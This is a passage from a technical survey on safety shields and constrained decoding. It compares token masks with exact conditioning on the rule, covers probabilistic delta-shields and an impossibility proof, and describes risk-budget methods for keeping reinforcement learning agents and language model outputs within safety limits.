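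The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues helps separate the two effects because every agent trained with its safety method in place. They compared replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the agents safe, and replacement, which acts after the choice, performed best on average across five learning algorithms. So correcting actions after the agent chooses them doesn't have to hurt performance if the agent trained with the corrections. The ranking may not carry over to text, because their masking method for continuous actions rescales the agent's whole range of actions to fit a smaller safe range, which has no equivalent in a vocabulary.

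### A language model that has never seen its mask

Training with the mask brought no benefit in Zhang's experiment with 600 training graphs, even though a language model that receives a mask only at deployment resembles the late-shielded car. During training, the program removed forbidden tokens from the model's 32 most probable candidates before it computed the error, so training did not teach the model to avoid them. The resulting parser scored 76.80 with the mask on, slightly below the 77.86 of a normally trained parser with the same mask. With the mask off, it scored 3.23, which shows that it had become dependent on the mask.

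The opposite results probably reflect different kinds of training. Brorholt's agents tried out actions and learned from the consequences, so a shield changed what they experienced. Zhang's parser learned to copy correct graphs, all of which already obeyed the rule. Normal training alone cut the probability the parser gave to forbidden tokens from about 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of the run, so the mask had little left to correct.

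This applies to a format that every training example follows. If a company adds its own list of banned words to a general model, the model has not been trained to avoid those words, so it is closer to the late-shielded car. Reinforcement learning under a token mask would test this directly, but neither experiment includes it.

In control research, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) also warn, in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, that a shield that waits until the last moment "might cause oscillations at the edge of the safe space". The agent repeatedly heads for the boundary and the shield pushes it back, so the agent may never finish its task. Their shield instead checks whether the agent's plan stays safe for the next several steps. If it doesn't, the shield simulates how the agent and the shield would continue together, and uses the result to find a better action.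 In grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best route.

Text can show a similar pattern, as in the output "infl- ation", where the model got around the word-length limit by splitting the word and continuing it. Checking after the model chose each token, instead of before, would not have helped because both checks intervene at the same point in the text. An earlier intervention might have led the model to a different word.

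### Choosing a placement

A mask requires access to the model's probabilities, or at least a way to pass a list of forbidden tokens to the program that runs the model. Redrawing single tokens requires only the ability to sample again from the same prefix. A developer who receives only finished answers can only check them and request new ones, so each failure requires generating another full answer.

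If the decoder can draw single tokens, the choice between masking tokens before the draw and checking them afterward usually depends on how much compute each check takes. When an automaton can look up all permitted tokens for a state in a table, masking takes little compute and there is little reason to redraw. When the checker is a parser, a simulator or another neural network, checking a few drawn tokens may be the only practical option.

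Masking also takes roughly the same time however likely the model is to choose a forbidden token, and a program can often prepare the mask while the model is still computing its probabilities. Redrawing slows down as forbidden tokens become more likely. This is fine for a batch of documents, but a voice assistant may pause noticeably when redrawing is slow.

The interventions also give operators different information. A full mask gives Z exactly, so an operator can record how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens. Redrawing shows which forbidden tokens the model proposed, but provides only an estimate of Z. The obvious estimate, one divided by the number of draws, is too high on average. Lipkin and colleagues correct this for plain redrawing by continuing until a second token passes. If n tokens failed in total, the estimate 1/(n + 1) is then correct on average.

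Neither method gives the model any sign of the intervention, because a rejected token never enters the prefix. A shield for tool calls can instead return a written explanation of the rejection, and in MENTOR's tests most models did better with such feedback than with masking added.

A check that looks only at the next token can lead to a dead end whether it acts before or after the model chooses. With the spell-checker switched on, a mask applied after "mortg" removes the entire vocabulary, and a decoder that redraws rejected tokens never stops. In one of Lipkin and colleagues' tasks, Llama 3.1 8B translated descriptions of goals into a formal language. When every token was checked but a valid ending wasn't guaranteed to remain, 18% of its answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 53% when the decoder developed five drafts at once and favoured those where the permitted tokens had more probability.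 The same change did not improve results in the two tasks where the check allowed a token only if a valid ending still existed.

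## Changing the model's output as little as possible

A shield that removes one token can change everything the model writes afterwards. Researchers judge minimal interference by how many steps the shield alters, how many behaviours it still permits, and how close the probabilities of finished texts stay to the base model's. A shield can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Few altered steps

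The k-stabilizing shields of Bloem and colleagues do not change a circuit design's output until that output would leave the winning region. They may then deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps, including the current one. If a second error occurs during this recovery period, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its own changes.

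To build the shield, a program first constructs a monitor that detects when the design leaves the winning region. It is then unclear which permitted output the design should have given. If the farm road has a green light and the design gives the highway one too, the correct output could have been green for the farm road alone or red for both. The monitor therefore tracks both possibilities and drops one when later outputs are inconsistent with it. A counter starts at k after each violation and falls by one per step, and another monitor records whether the shield changed the last output.

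The program combines these parts with the rules into a safety game. The shield loses if its output breaks a rule or if it deviates outside a recovery period. The program starts with k = 1 and raises k until the shield has a winning strategy.

For the traffic light, this took a fraction of a second and produced a shield with k = 1. The shield corrected the planted bug by showing red to both roads for a single step. It could also have kept the farm road green for another step, which the rules allow, but then it would have had to correct the next output too.

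Bloem and colleagues also tried nine combinations of rules for a bus arbiter, the part of a chip that decides which component may use a shared connection. Six took from 0.1 seconds to about four minutes and needed k = 1 or k = 2. The other three had not finished after an hour, though none had more than 23 states. The worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of states, because the monitor may have to track any combination of those states.

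For some rules, no k is large enough. One example in the paper works like a rule that a text must use either British or American spelling throughout. Suppose the first word the design writes that differs between the two is misspelled as "coluor". The shield must change it to "colour" or "color", and if the design then follows the other convention, the shield must correct every such word in the rest of the text.

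A circuit can behave like this because it receives no information about the shield's corrections. A language model computes its next probabilities from the corrected prefix, so after "colour" it will probably continue in British spelling. This may make corrections shorter in text than in hardware. But one replaced word near the start can also lead to an entirely different answer, so the number of altered steps is a poor measure of how much the text has changed.

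### Many permitted behaviours

Classical preemptive shields and the budget mask are both maximally permissive: they forbid a step only if nothing could guarantee the rule afterwards.

A safety rule always has a single most permissive shield. If one shield safely permits a certain token and another safely permits a different one, a third can permit both, because the shield can still keep the rule after either token. This argument fails in endless runs for rules that require something to happen eventually. Postponing a required warning by one step does no harm, but if the shield permits this at every step, the warning may never come. A token limit removes this problem for text, though permissiveness can still conflict with safety when a rule tolerates a small probability of harm.

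Permissiveness depends only on which texts the model can still write, not on how likely each one is. A mask can allow every acceptable text and still cause the model to usually write a text that the base model almost never wrote.

### The closest distribution

To compare probabilities, let P(y) be the probability that the base model writes the text y. For a prefix u, let h(u) be its future validity, the probability that the base model would finish it acceptably if left alone. For the empty prefix, h(∅) is the share of all the base model's texts that are acceptable. Conditioning the base model on the rule means keeping only the acceptable texts and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one:

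$$G(y) = \begin{cases} P(y)\,/\,h(\varnothing) & \text{if } y \text{ is acceptable} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that G is the closest distribution to P that always satisfies the rule. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y) \log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

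This divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which Q changed each text's probability, taken over the texts that Q produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Now let Q be any distribution that produces only acceptable texts. On those texts P(y) equals h(∅) times G(y), and substituting this into the definition gives

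$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = D(Q \,\|\, G) - \log h(\varnothing)$$

The last term is the same for every Q, so the divergence is smallest when D(Q‖G) is zero, which happens only if Q is G.

Conditioning also preserves the relative probabilities of acceptable texts. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the base model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If the rule accepts both sentences, this ratio stays the same after conditioning.

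A decoder needs this distribution one token at a time. The conditioned model begins a text with the prefix u with probability P(u)h(u)/h(∅). Dividing the same expression for the longer prefix uv by this one gives the probability of the next token v:

$$G(v \mid u) = \frac{P(v \mid u)\, h(uv)}{h(u)}$$

To change the model's output as little as possible, the decoder has to multiply each token's probability by the future validity of the prefix it leads to. Probability theorists call this reweighting a Doob h-transform. A mask that checks only whether an acceptable ending is still reachable multiplies every permitted token's probability by 1 instead. Nie, Meng and colleagues prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) that the mask is exact only if all permitted tokens have the same future validity.

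### A likely token with unlikely endings

Suppose the model must choose between two tokens. Token A has probability 0.9, but only 1% of the base model's continuations after it are acceptable. Token B has probability 0.1, and 50% of the continuations after it are acceptable. To keep the sums simple, assume that one more token finishes the text. The share of acceptable texts is then

$$h(\varnothing) = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059$$

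A mask keeps both A and B because each has an acceptable ending. The model therefore outputs A 90% of the time, and the mask removes the bad endings at the next step. Under exact conditioning, A has probability 0.009 / 0.059, or about 15%.

| | First token is A | Acceptable texts | Divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 5.9% | 0 |
| Local mask | 90% | 100% | 4.21 nats |
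| Exact conditioning | 15% | 100% | 2.83 nats |

The mask makes acceptable endings after A 100 times as likely as they were under the base model, and those after B twice as likely. Its divergence is therefore 0.9 log 100 + 0.1 log 2, or 4.21 nats. Exact conditioning makes every acceptable text about 17 times as likely, so its divergence is the logarithm of that factor, 2.83 nats.

Token A leads to a soft dead end. Acceptable endings still exist after it, so the other two kinds of minimal interference both require a shield not to interfere with A. The mask then has to force an ending that the model would have written only 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues give a more natural example, in which the rule forbids the word "malaria". Exact conditioning would lower the probability of an opening such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", because it usually leads to the forbidden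 word. A mask lets the model write the opening and blocks only the word itself.

Both methods can keep the 5.9% of texts that were already acceptable and must replace the other 94.1%. They differ in the replacements they produce, so counting changed texts would not distinguish them.

A decoder can sample from the conditioned distribution by discarding each unacceptable text and starting again, but here that takes about 17 tries on average (1 / 0.059 ≈ 16.9). A decoder that kept A and retried only the ending would need 100 tries on average after A, and its output would still have the mask's distribution. Alpay and Senturk construct a similar case with a language of only two strings, in which the mask chooses the less likely first token 40% of the time, compared with 6.25% under exact conditioning.

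### How large the bias is

Park and colleagues drew attention to this bias in 2024 with their work on grammar-aligned decoding, which tries to sample grammatical texts in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from that work, in which a grammar accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the base model gives every digit probability 1/2, exact conditioning gives each string probability 1/17. A mask gives 00000 probability 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the remaining zeros. The other strings get 1/32 each. The base model gives all 17 strings the same probability, so the whole bias comes from the shape of the grammar.

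Nie and colleagues measured the bias with a real model, Qwen3-8B, on JSON formats that allow only a short list of exact strings. For such a list, a program can compute both distributions without sampling. The table gives the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. This distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.75 in the example with A and B.

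| Strings allowed | Distance between mask and exact conditioning | What the mask changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | Status "error": 27% instead of 8% |
| 4 | 0.42 | Type "b": 44% instead of 2% |
| 18 | 0.17 | Shifts across several fields |
| 24 | 0.68 | Favours a different web address |
| 2,000 | 0.24 | One particular code: 12% instead of 1% |

A program that acted on the first format would receive an error status about three times too often, although every record would be valid.

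The work also covers speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small model draft several tokens. The large model then accepts or rejects them by a procedure that preserves its own distribution. Nie and colleagues prove that adding a mask to this procedure reproduces the mask's distribution, including its bias, so it does not give exact conditioning. In 33 tests, the outputs were within 0.007 of this prediction.

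Their largest figure, a distance of 0.996 for balanced brackets with Qwen3-8B, calls for some caution. A later run confirmed the gap, but the model almost never wrote balanced brackets in that run, so exact conditioning put nearly all the probability on the empty string, which the grammar also accepts. The mask did produce brackets. Exact conditioning preserves the relative probabilities the model gives to acceptable texts, so if the specification accepts an empty answer, that may be the most probable output.

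Enforcing a budget with a mask can create a large bias even when the rule is simple. In one calculation, a sequence of 30 binary digits may contain at most 15 ones, and the base model writes a one with probability 0.7 each time. The mask changes nothing until the sequence has 15 ones, then forces every remaining digit to be zero. The resulting distribution is at a distance of 0.91 from exact conditioning, which intervenes from the start by lowering the probability that the first digit is a one from 0.7 to 0.48. A budget mask for ordinary text has the same weakness because it also intervenes only near the end.

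Özgü and colleagues found a smaller bias with more realistic grammars. They asked Mistral-7B for formulas about four-bit numbers under 14 grammars. The masked distribution diverged from exact conditioning by about 0.16 nats on average, with a range from 0.006 to 0.52. These figures probably understate the bias, because the group compared probabilities only among the valid texts in a sample of 1,000 from the base model. The comparison leaves out any text that masked decoding often produces but that didn't appear in the sample.

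### Estimating future validity

If the next-token probabilities depend only on the state of an automaton, a program can compute future validity backwards from the acceptable endings, much as it computes the distance to acceptance. It replaces the minimum over tokens with an average weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$h(u) = \sum_v P(v \mid u)\, h(uv)$$

Computing exact values by grouping prefixes by state took less than a millisecond for the 30-digit example, which has 614 million valid strings but only 496 states. A real language model's probabilities depend on the whole prefix, so this grouping no longer gives exact values. Nie and colleagues instead ran Qwen3-8B on every prefix of the allowed strings. For the list of 2,000 strings, these prefixes formed a tree with 4,232 nodes.

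They used these exact values to correct a working speculative decoder. Averaged over the four smallest formats, the distance from exact conditioning fell from 0.350 to 0.017, and speed fell from 91.7 to 81.1 tokens per second. The slowdown is modest, but the method needs a list that a program can enumerate in advance. For context-free grammars in general, Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logic puzzle. This holds even if the base model picks every token independently of the ones before it.

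An approximation that takes little compute can make the bias worse. One such estimate looks a single step ahead and adds up the probabilities of the tokens that the grammar would permit there, reusing probabilities that the decoder has already computed. With a toy model, this reduced the distance for balanced brackets from 0.418 to 0.359 but increased it for three of four JSON formats. In these formats, one token determines much of the text that must follow, and looking a single step ahead doesn't show how likely the model is to generate that text.

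The decoder can also let the model finish each candidate several times and count the successes. With eight trial endings per candidate, the distance for brackets fell to 0.018, but this took about 86 extra model runs for every position in the text. Eight trials can also miss rare successes. After token A, all eight would fail 92% of the time, and the decoder would wrongly treat A as having no acceptable ending.

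The required accuracy depends on how often the model succeeds. Nie and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within δ of the true future validity, the distance from exact conditioning at one step is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\bar h - \delta}$$

where h̄ is the average future validity under the mask, provided that it exceeds δ. In the example, h̄ is 0.059, so an error of one percentage point gives a bound of about 0.20. Errors of that size could move the probability of A from 15% to anywhere between 0 and 27%. When acceptable texts are rare, small errors in the estimates have large effects.

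SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues, learns the estimate in advance. Software that uses a grammar to mask tokens already keeps a parser state, which records the structure of the text so far, and a lexer state, which records progress within the current word or symbol. The researchers generated 1,000 texts per grammar from the base model without a mask, replayed them through the parser, and recorded both states and the chosen token at each step. They then trained a small classifier on these records to predict whether the finished text would be valid. During decoding, SHIM multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the classifier's prediction. It never adds a token that the mask removed, so the output remains grammatical.

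| Method | Average divergence over 14 grammars | Average seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| Mask with SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| Mask with SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| ASAp, the method of Park and colleagues | 0.351 | 16.62 |

ASAp records the dead ends it reaches and steers later samples away from them, so it improves as it generates more texts. The experiment limited ASAp to 100 texts per grammar because of the computation required, and it might have scored better with more. The logistic regression ran faster than the plain mask, probably because it avoided choices that force long endings.

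The logistic regression reduced the divergence on three of four database queries. On the fourth, the only one that combined two tables, it increased the divergence from 0.251 to 0.375. SHIM also needs a base model that produces valid text fairly often. If only one text in a million is valid, 1,000 training texts will almost certainly contain no valid examples to learn from.

Another correction requires no training. For each masked text, a decoder can multiply together the values of Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens, from every step. The smaller the product, the more the mask inflated that text's probability. In the example, the product is 0.01 for a text that starts with A and 0.5 for one that starts with B. The decoder can write several masked drafts and pick one at random, with chances proportional to these products. Lipkin and colleagues used a similar idea with the five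 drafts in their experiment. The result approaches exact conditioning as the number of drafts grows, but slowly when the mask makes a soft dead end more likely. With five drafts, the chosen text would still start with A 62% of the time, because often all five do. With twenty drafts, this would fall to 27%.

### Limits on guaranteed generation

Fine-tuning a model to write only acceptable texts may avoid these drawbacks, but it cannot rule out forbidden texts. As Kim and colleagues point out, standard training never reduces the probability of any token to exactly zero.

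They also prove a more general limit, under the widely held assumption that P ≠ NP. For some base model and rule, both computable in time polynomial in the length of the text, no polynomial-time token-by-token model has the conditioned distribution.

In the proof, the base model writes a logic puzzle followed by a guess at its solution, and the rule accepts the text if the guess is right, which is easy to check. The conditioned model gives a puzzle positive probability only if the puzzle has a solution. A quick way to run the conditioned model token by token could therefore be used to determine whether any given puzzle is solvable, which no quick method can do if P ≠ NP. A mask that checks whether an acceptable ending exists would be hard to compute for the same reason, because a prefix that ends with an unsolvable puzzle is a dead end.

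Discarding whole texts still works for such a rule, but it can take a very long time. GUARD, the method of Kim and colleagues, first trains a model P′ to imitate the conditioned distribution G and then discards its unacceptable texts. If G′ is the distribution of the texts that remain, then

$$D(G \,\|\, P') = D(G \,\|\, G') - \log(\text{acceptance rate of } P')$$

The first term on the right measures the remaining bias, and the second grows with the number of discarded texts. Neither can be negative, so training that reduces the left side lowers the upper bound on each.

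In one test, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens that included the word "amazing". The base model did this once in about 435 tries. After training on up to 800,000 samples, GUARD needed about 2.4 tries, and its texts were almost as varied as those of exact conditioning. Prompting the model to use the word also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became much more alike, and "amazing" tended to appear near the beginning. In another test, GPT-2 had to give stories with sad openings a happy ending, and GUARD reduced the average number of tries from 200 to about 3.3.

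The tests cover short texts and rules that a program can check. GUARD checks only finished texts, so it can't show the reader anything until a text has passed.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

A biased distribution need not lead to worse answers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, a mask never lowers the chance of sampling a correct answer that the rule allows. At each step, the mask divides the probability of a permitted token by the total probability of all permitted tokens, which is at most 1, so the probability of an allowed answer cannot fall.

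The mask also makes wrong answers that the rule allows more likely. The proof compares the mask with unconstrained decoding, not with exact conditioning. Suppose the correct answer is the acceptable ending after B. Its probability is 5% under the base model, 10% with the mask, and 85% with exact conditioning. If the correct answer is instead the acceptable ending after A, the probabilities are 0.9%, 90% and 15%, so the mask does much better. Staying close to the base model helps accuracy only if the base model tends to give correct answers higher probability than other acceptable answers.

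Several earlier studies found that models solve problems less accurately when they have to write their reasoning inside JSON. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of this loss to differences in the prompts and output formats. To separate these effects from masking, they compared masked and unmasked decoding with the same prompts and formats. In one task, six Qwen models reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of four names, and a second model then extracted the answers. Requiring the extracted answer to be exactly four letters raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

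Across the experiments, rules that excluded impossible answers helped most consistently, with gains of up to 17.4%. Rules that only enforced a format helped less, since the models often followed the format anyway. The choice of format had mixed effects. On the letter task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 77% when it reasoned inside JSON and 89.9% when it reasoned freely first, with masks in both cases. Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON, scoring 78.4% compared with 72.4% when it reasoned freely first.

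Constraints on the reasoning are riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally improved their results in mathematics, but it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on the AIME 2026 competition problems by 6.6%. The proof doesn't cover this case, because a rule about reasoning can exclude the reasoning that would have led the model to the correct answer.

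## Why a probabilistic shield cannot keep both promises

In the travel example, the classical shield blocked the agent from paying for the hotel before the flight search, however unlikely the flights were to sell out. If they sell out once in a thousand searches, a user with an expiring hotel offer may prefer to take the chance. The rule would then let the agent end up with a hotel and no flight with probability at most ν, for example 1%.

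When ν is zero, one shield can keep every agent within the limit and leave every agent that already respects it unchanged. For any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there are processes in which no shield can do both.

### Small risks add up

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced what researchers now call delta-shields. For each action a, a program computes r(a), the smallest possible probability of an eventual violation after that action. This figure assumes that the agent makes the safest choices from then on. If r* is the lowest value among the available actions, the shield permits a when

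$$\delta \cdot r(a) \le r^*$$

With δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it permits actions that carry up to twice the minimum risk, and with δ = 0, it permits every action. It always permits the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

A learning agent playing Pac-Man against one ghost won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. Against three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was not far enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent.

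Jansen and colleagues note that a series of bad choices can still break the rule with high probability. The value r(a) assumes safe choices later, but the shield doesn't enforce them. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues) illustrates this with a three-step process. At each of the first two steps, the agent can take a safe action or a risky one that causes a violation 10% of the time. The third step always carries a 10% risk. The total risk is 10% with no risky action, 19% with one and 27.1% with two.

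Suppose the limit is 20%. A delta-shield with δ = 0.5 permits the risky action at the first step, because its 19% risk is less than twice the minimum of 10%. If the agent gets through that step, the shield permits the risky action again for the same reason, and taking it both times brings the total risk to 27.1%. To stay within the limit, the shield must permit the second risky action only if the first action was safe, so it has to keep track of what the agent did.

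A fixed cap on the risk of each token has the same problem. If each of 1,000 tokens carries a 0.1% risk of harm, the chance of harm somewhere in the text is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that also ignores past risk, to keep the computation manageable. The shield can therefore reach states where no action meets its safety threshold. In those states, it permits only the safest action and those nearly as safe.

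One remedy is to divide the total risk budget among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risk budgets of all steps add up to at most ε, the total risk is at most ε, provided that a backup policy meets this limit from the start. The proof uses the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. A 1% limit divided equally over 1,000 tokens leaves 0.001% for each, which is probably too small for any judge of harmful text to measure. A fixed division can also block a token that exceeds its share even if the earlier tokens carried no risk.

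### The impossibility proof

More careful accounting can make a shield less strict, but it can't remove the conflict. The proof by Heck and colleagues uses only five states: a start, a left and a right branch, a good ending and a bad ending. The process moves left or right with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses the good or the bad ending, with a 50% limit on bad endings.

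| Agent | Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Chance of a bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bad | Good | 50% |
| B | Good | Bad | 50% |
| C | Bad | Bad | 100% |

A permissive shield must leave A and B unchanged, because both stay within the limit. With the same shield, C behaves exactly as A would if the process goes left and exactly as B would if it goes right. The shield therefore has to allow the bad ending in both cases, so C always ends badly. Blocking the bad ending on one side would prevent this, but it would also change A or B.

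Random interventions don't help, since permissiveness requires the shield to leave A and B alone every time. The two promises conflict because the total risk depends on what the agent would do on both sides, and the shield observes only one. Observing one side is enough when the limit is zero, because a bad choice on either side then breaks the rule by itself.

The full proof covers other limits by adding fixed chances of a good or bad ending before the fork. With a limit of 10%, for example, the process could end badly before the fork 5% of the time, reach the fork 10% of the time and end well otherwise. The total chance of a bad ending then stays within 10% exactly when at most half of the runs that reach the fork end badly.

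### The same fork in a text

Heck and colleagues don't discuss language models, so applying their proof to text is an inference. Suppose a model begins its answer with L or R, each with probability 50%, and then ends it either harmlessly or harmfully. The operator accepts harmful endings in at most half of the answers. A model that ends harmfully only after L or only after R meets this limit, but a model that ends harmfully after both exceeds it.

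After L, a shield can read the model's probabilities for the current text, but it has no record of what the model would have written after R. The earlier argument therefore still applies even though the model, instead of the environment, now makes the random choice, because all three models give L and R the same probabilities. For a limit of 10%, each model could begin with L 10% of the time, with R 10% of the time, and otherwise with a token that always leads to a harmless answer.

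Delta-shields add little within a single answer. From any viable prefix, the decoder can reach an acceptable ending with certainty, so the smallest achievable risk is zero. A delta-shield with δ above zero then permits only tokens that keep this risk at zero, just as the budget mask does. Probabilities become useful when tools or users may respond, or when the shield lets the model choose the rest of the text.

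### Two ways around the theorem

The theorem concerns shields that must work with any agent, but a decoder's shield usually serves one known model and can run that model on the branch the model didn't take. In the example, after L, the shield can look up the next-token probabilities for the prefix R. If the model would end badly after only one of the two prefixes, the shield does nothing. If it would end badly after both, the shield always blocks the same one of the two bad endings.

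This takes one extra model run here, but a real text has far too many branches to check, so the shield can sample some of them instead. If 300 independent answers to a prompt are all harmless, an operator can be 95% confident that the model's rate of harm on that prompt is below 1%, since a higher rate would produce 300 harmless answers less than 5% of the time. The promise is then statistical and depends on the judge that labels the answers, and the shield has to sample another 300 answers for every new prompt. Value-filtered decoding instead learns to estimate the risk of a prefix in advance.

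Another way around the theorem is to require more information from the agent. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their shield is safe and, under some conditions, also admits every safe policy. (A policy is a complete way of choosing actions.) This seems to contradict the theorem, but their agents must also declare how to divide the remaining risk budget among the possible next states. The shield accepts a declaration only if

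$$\mathbb{E}[\text{next budget}] \le \text{current budget}$$

In the fork, the budget starts at 0.5. Agent A declares a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right, which averages 0.5, and Agent B declares the reverse. The shield can now tell A and B apart before the process moves. Agent C would need a budget of 1 on both sides, and the shield rejects that declaration because its average of 1 exceeds 0.5.

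*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used such budgets for processes with known probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the method to probabilities estimated from samples. They compute a range for each probability and plan for the worst values in those ranges. In their experiments, shields that treated the estimates as exact often exceeded the risk limit when samples were scarce. Shields built for the worst values stayed within the limit but earned less reward, and in one Pac-Man variant the smallest samples were too small to construct a shield.

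An ordinary language model doesn't declare risk budgets, so a separate component would have to divide the risk among its possible next tokens.

### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield without this extra information has to make an assumption about the other branches. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest possible behaviour there, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the most dangerous.

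The optimistic shield tracks incurred risk, which measures how much more dangerous the agent's choices have been than the safest ones:

$$\mathrm{irisk} = \sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr)$$

Here Pr(h_k) is the probability of the history up to step k. V_min is the smallest achievable risk in the current state s_k, and Q_min is the smallest achievable risk after the agent's choice d_k, which may be a probability distribution over actions. The pessimistic shield tracks incurred safety, which measures how much danger the agent has avoided compared with the worst possible behaviour. Its formula replaces the difference in brackets with V_max − Q_max.

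Suppose the limit in the three-step process is 0.2 and the agent chooses the safe or the risky action with equal probability at the first step.

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the choice | 0.1 at best | 0.271 at worst |
| Risk after the choice | 0.145 at best | 0.2305 at worst |
| Score | Incurred risk 0.045 | Incurred safety 0.0405 |
| Requirement | At most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | At least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
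| Decision | Allow | Block |

The coin toss is acceptable unless the agent takes the risky action at the second step. In that case, the optimistic shield's score rises to 0.0855 if the first action was risky and to 0.09 if it was safe. Both are below 0.1, so the shield allows the risky second action either way, and the total risk is 23.05%, above the limit. The pessimistic shield replaces the coin toss with the safe action, which raises incurred safety to 0.081. It can then allow the risky second action, for a total risk of 19%.

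The optimistic shield leaves every safe agent unchanged but guarantees only that the choices along the current path could belong to some safe agent. The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit, but it may block an agent whenever its choices so far could belong to an unsafe one. In the five-state fork, the pessimistic shield blocks both bad endings, while the optimistic shield allows them.

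Both shields would probably work poorly on long texts. The optimistic shield multiplies each risk by the probability of the text so far. If the model gave each of the first ten tokens a probability of 0.5, that product is about 0.001, and even a certain harmful ending adds only 0.1 percentage points to the score. With a limit of 1%, the shield would allow that ending and could also allow harmful endings on a thousand other branches. The pessimistic shield has the opposite problem. As long as there is room to write something harmful, the worst case is certain harm, so a harmless beginning barely improves the score.

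### Building a shield from past behaviour

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. In the fork, one such shield allows a bad ending with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, so the overall probability of a bad ending is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Each value of p gives a different saturated shield, and none of them allows everything that another does. The designer has to decide how to divide the risk between the two sides, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave that decision to the agent.

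Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. Instead, they work toward one incrementally. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's past choices. They add each choice to the permitted set if even the worst agent allowed by the enlarged shield would stay within the limit. The order matters because adding a useless risky choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a useful one later in the log.

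The online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each run. It blocks an unfamiliar risky choice the first time and may permit it in later runs. Updating during a run would be unsafe. In the fork, a run that goes left would make the shield permit the bad ending on the left, and a run that goes right would make it permit the one on the right. Either change is safe by itself, but together they let agent C end badly every time. A chat service could make this mistake if it gave each conversation its own copy of the shield and updated the copies separately.

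The experiments covered a slippery corridor, a power management system and two drone delivery grids. A greedy agent pursued reward, a timid one preferred safe choices and a third acted at random. The smallest achievable risk was zero in every case, so the original delta-shield permitted no risk. The table therefore shows an additive version, which limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio. In the last two columns, the first figure is the risk and the second is the share of choices the shield allowed.

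| Task and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Additive delta-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 47.9%, nearly all | 5.0%, 84.8% |
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.2% |
| Smaller drone grid, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 24.0%, nearly all | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Smaller drone grid, timid | 20% | 1.4% | 1.4%, nearly all | 1.1%, 85.5% |

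The delta-shield tended to permit almost everything or almost nothing. The shield built from a log kept the risk within the limit in every test, but it also blocked about one in seven choices by an agent whose risk was already far below the limit, as the last row shows. The online version was usually only slightly stricter, and even the slowest test ran at about 700 decisions per second.

The logs contained a million steps, and the largest process had about 87,000 states. A shield for text would need the same prefixes to recur, which rarely happens after the first few words of an answer. Heck and colleagues also tested shields that consider only the current state, which would correspond to grouping prefixes by their state in an automaton. With the greedy agent and a 20% limit, this version allowed 92.4% of choices in power management, compared with 90.8% for the version that used the history.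 In the larger drone grid, it allowed 16.0%, compared with 74.3%.

### A budget for harm within one text

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, also make a decoder keep track of the past. Their system, InferenceGuard, adds a safety budget to the decoder's state. A cost model scores the text as it grows, and the remaining budget z changes according to

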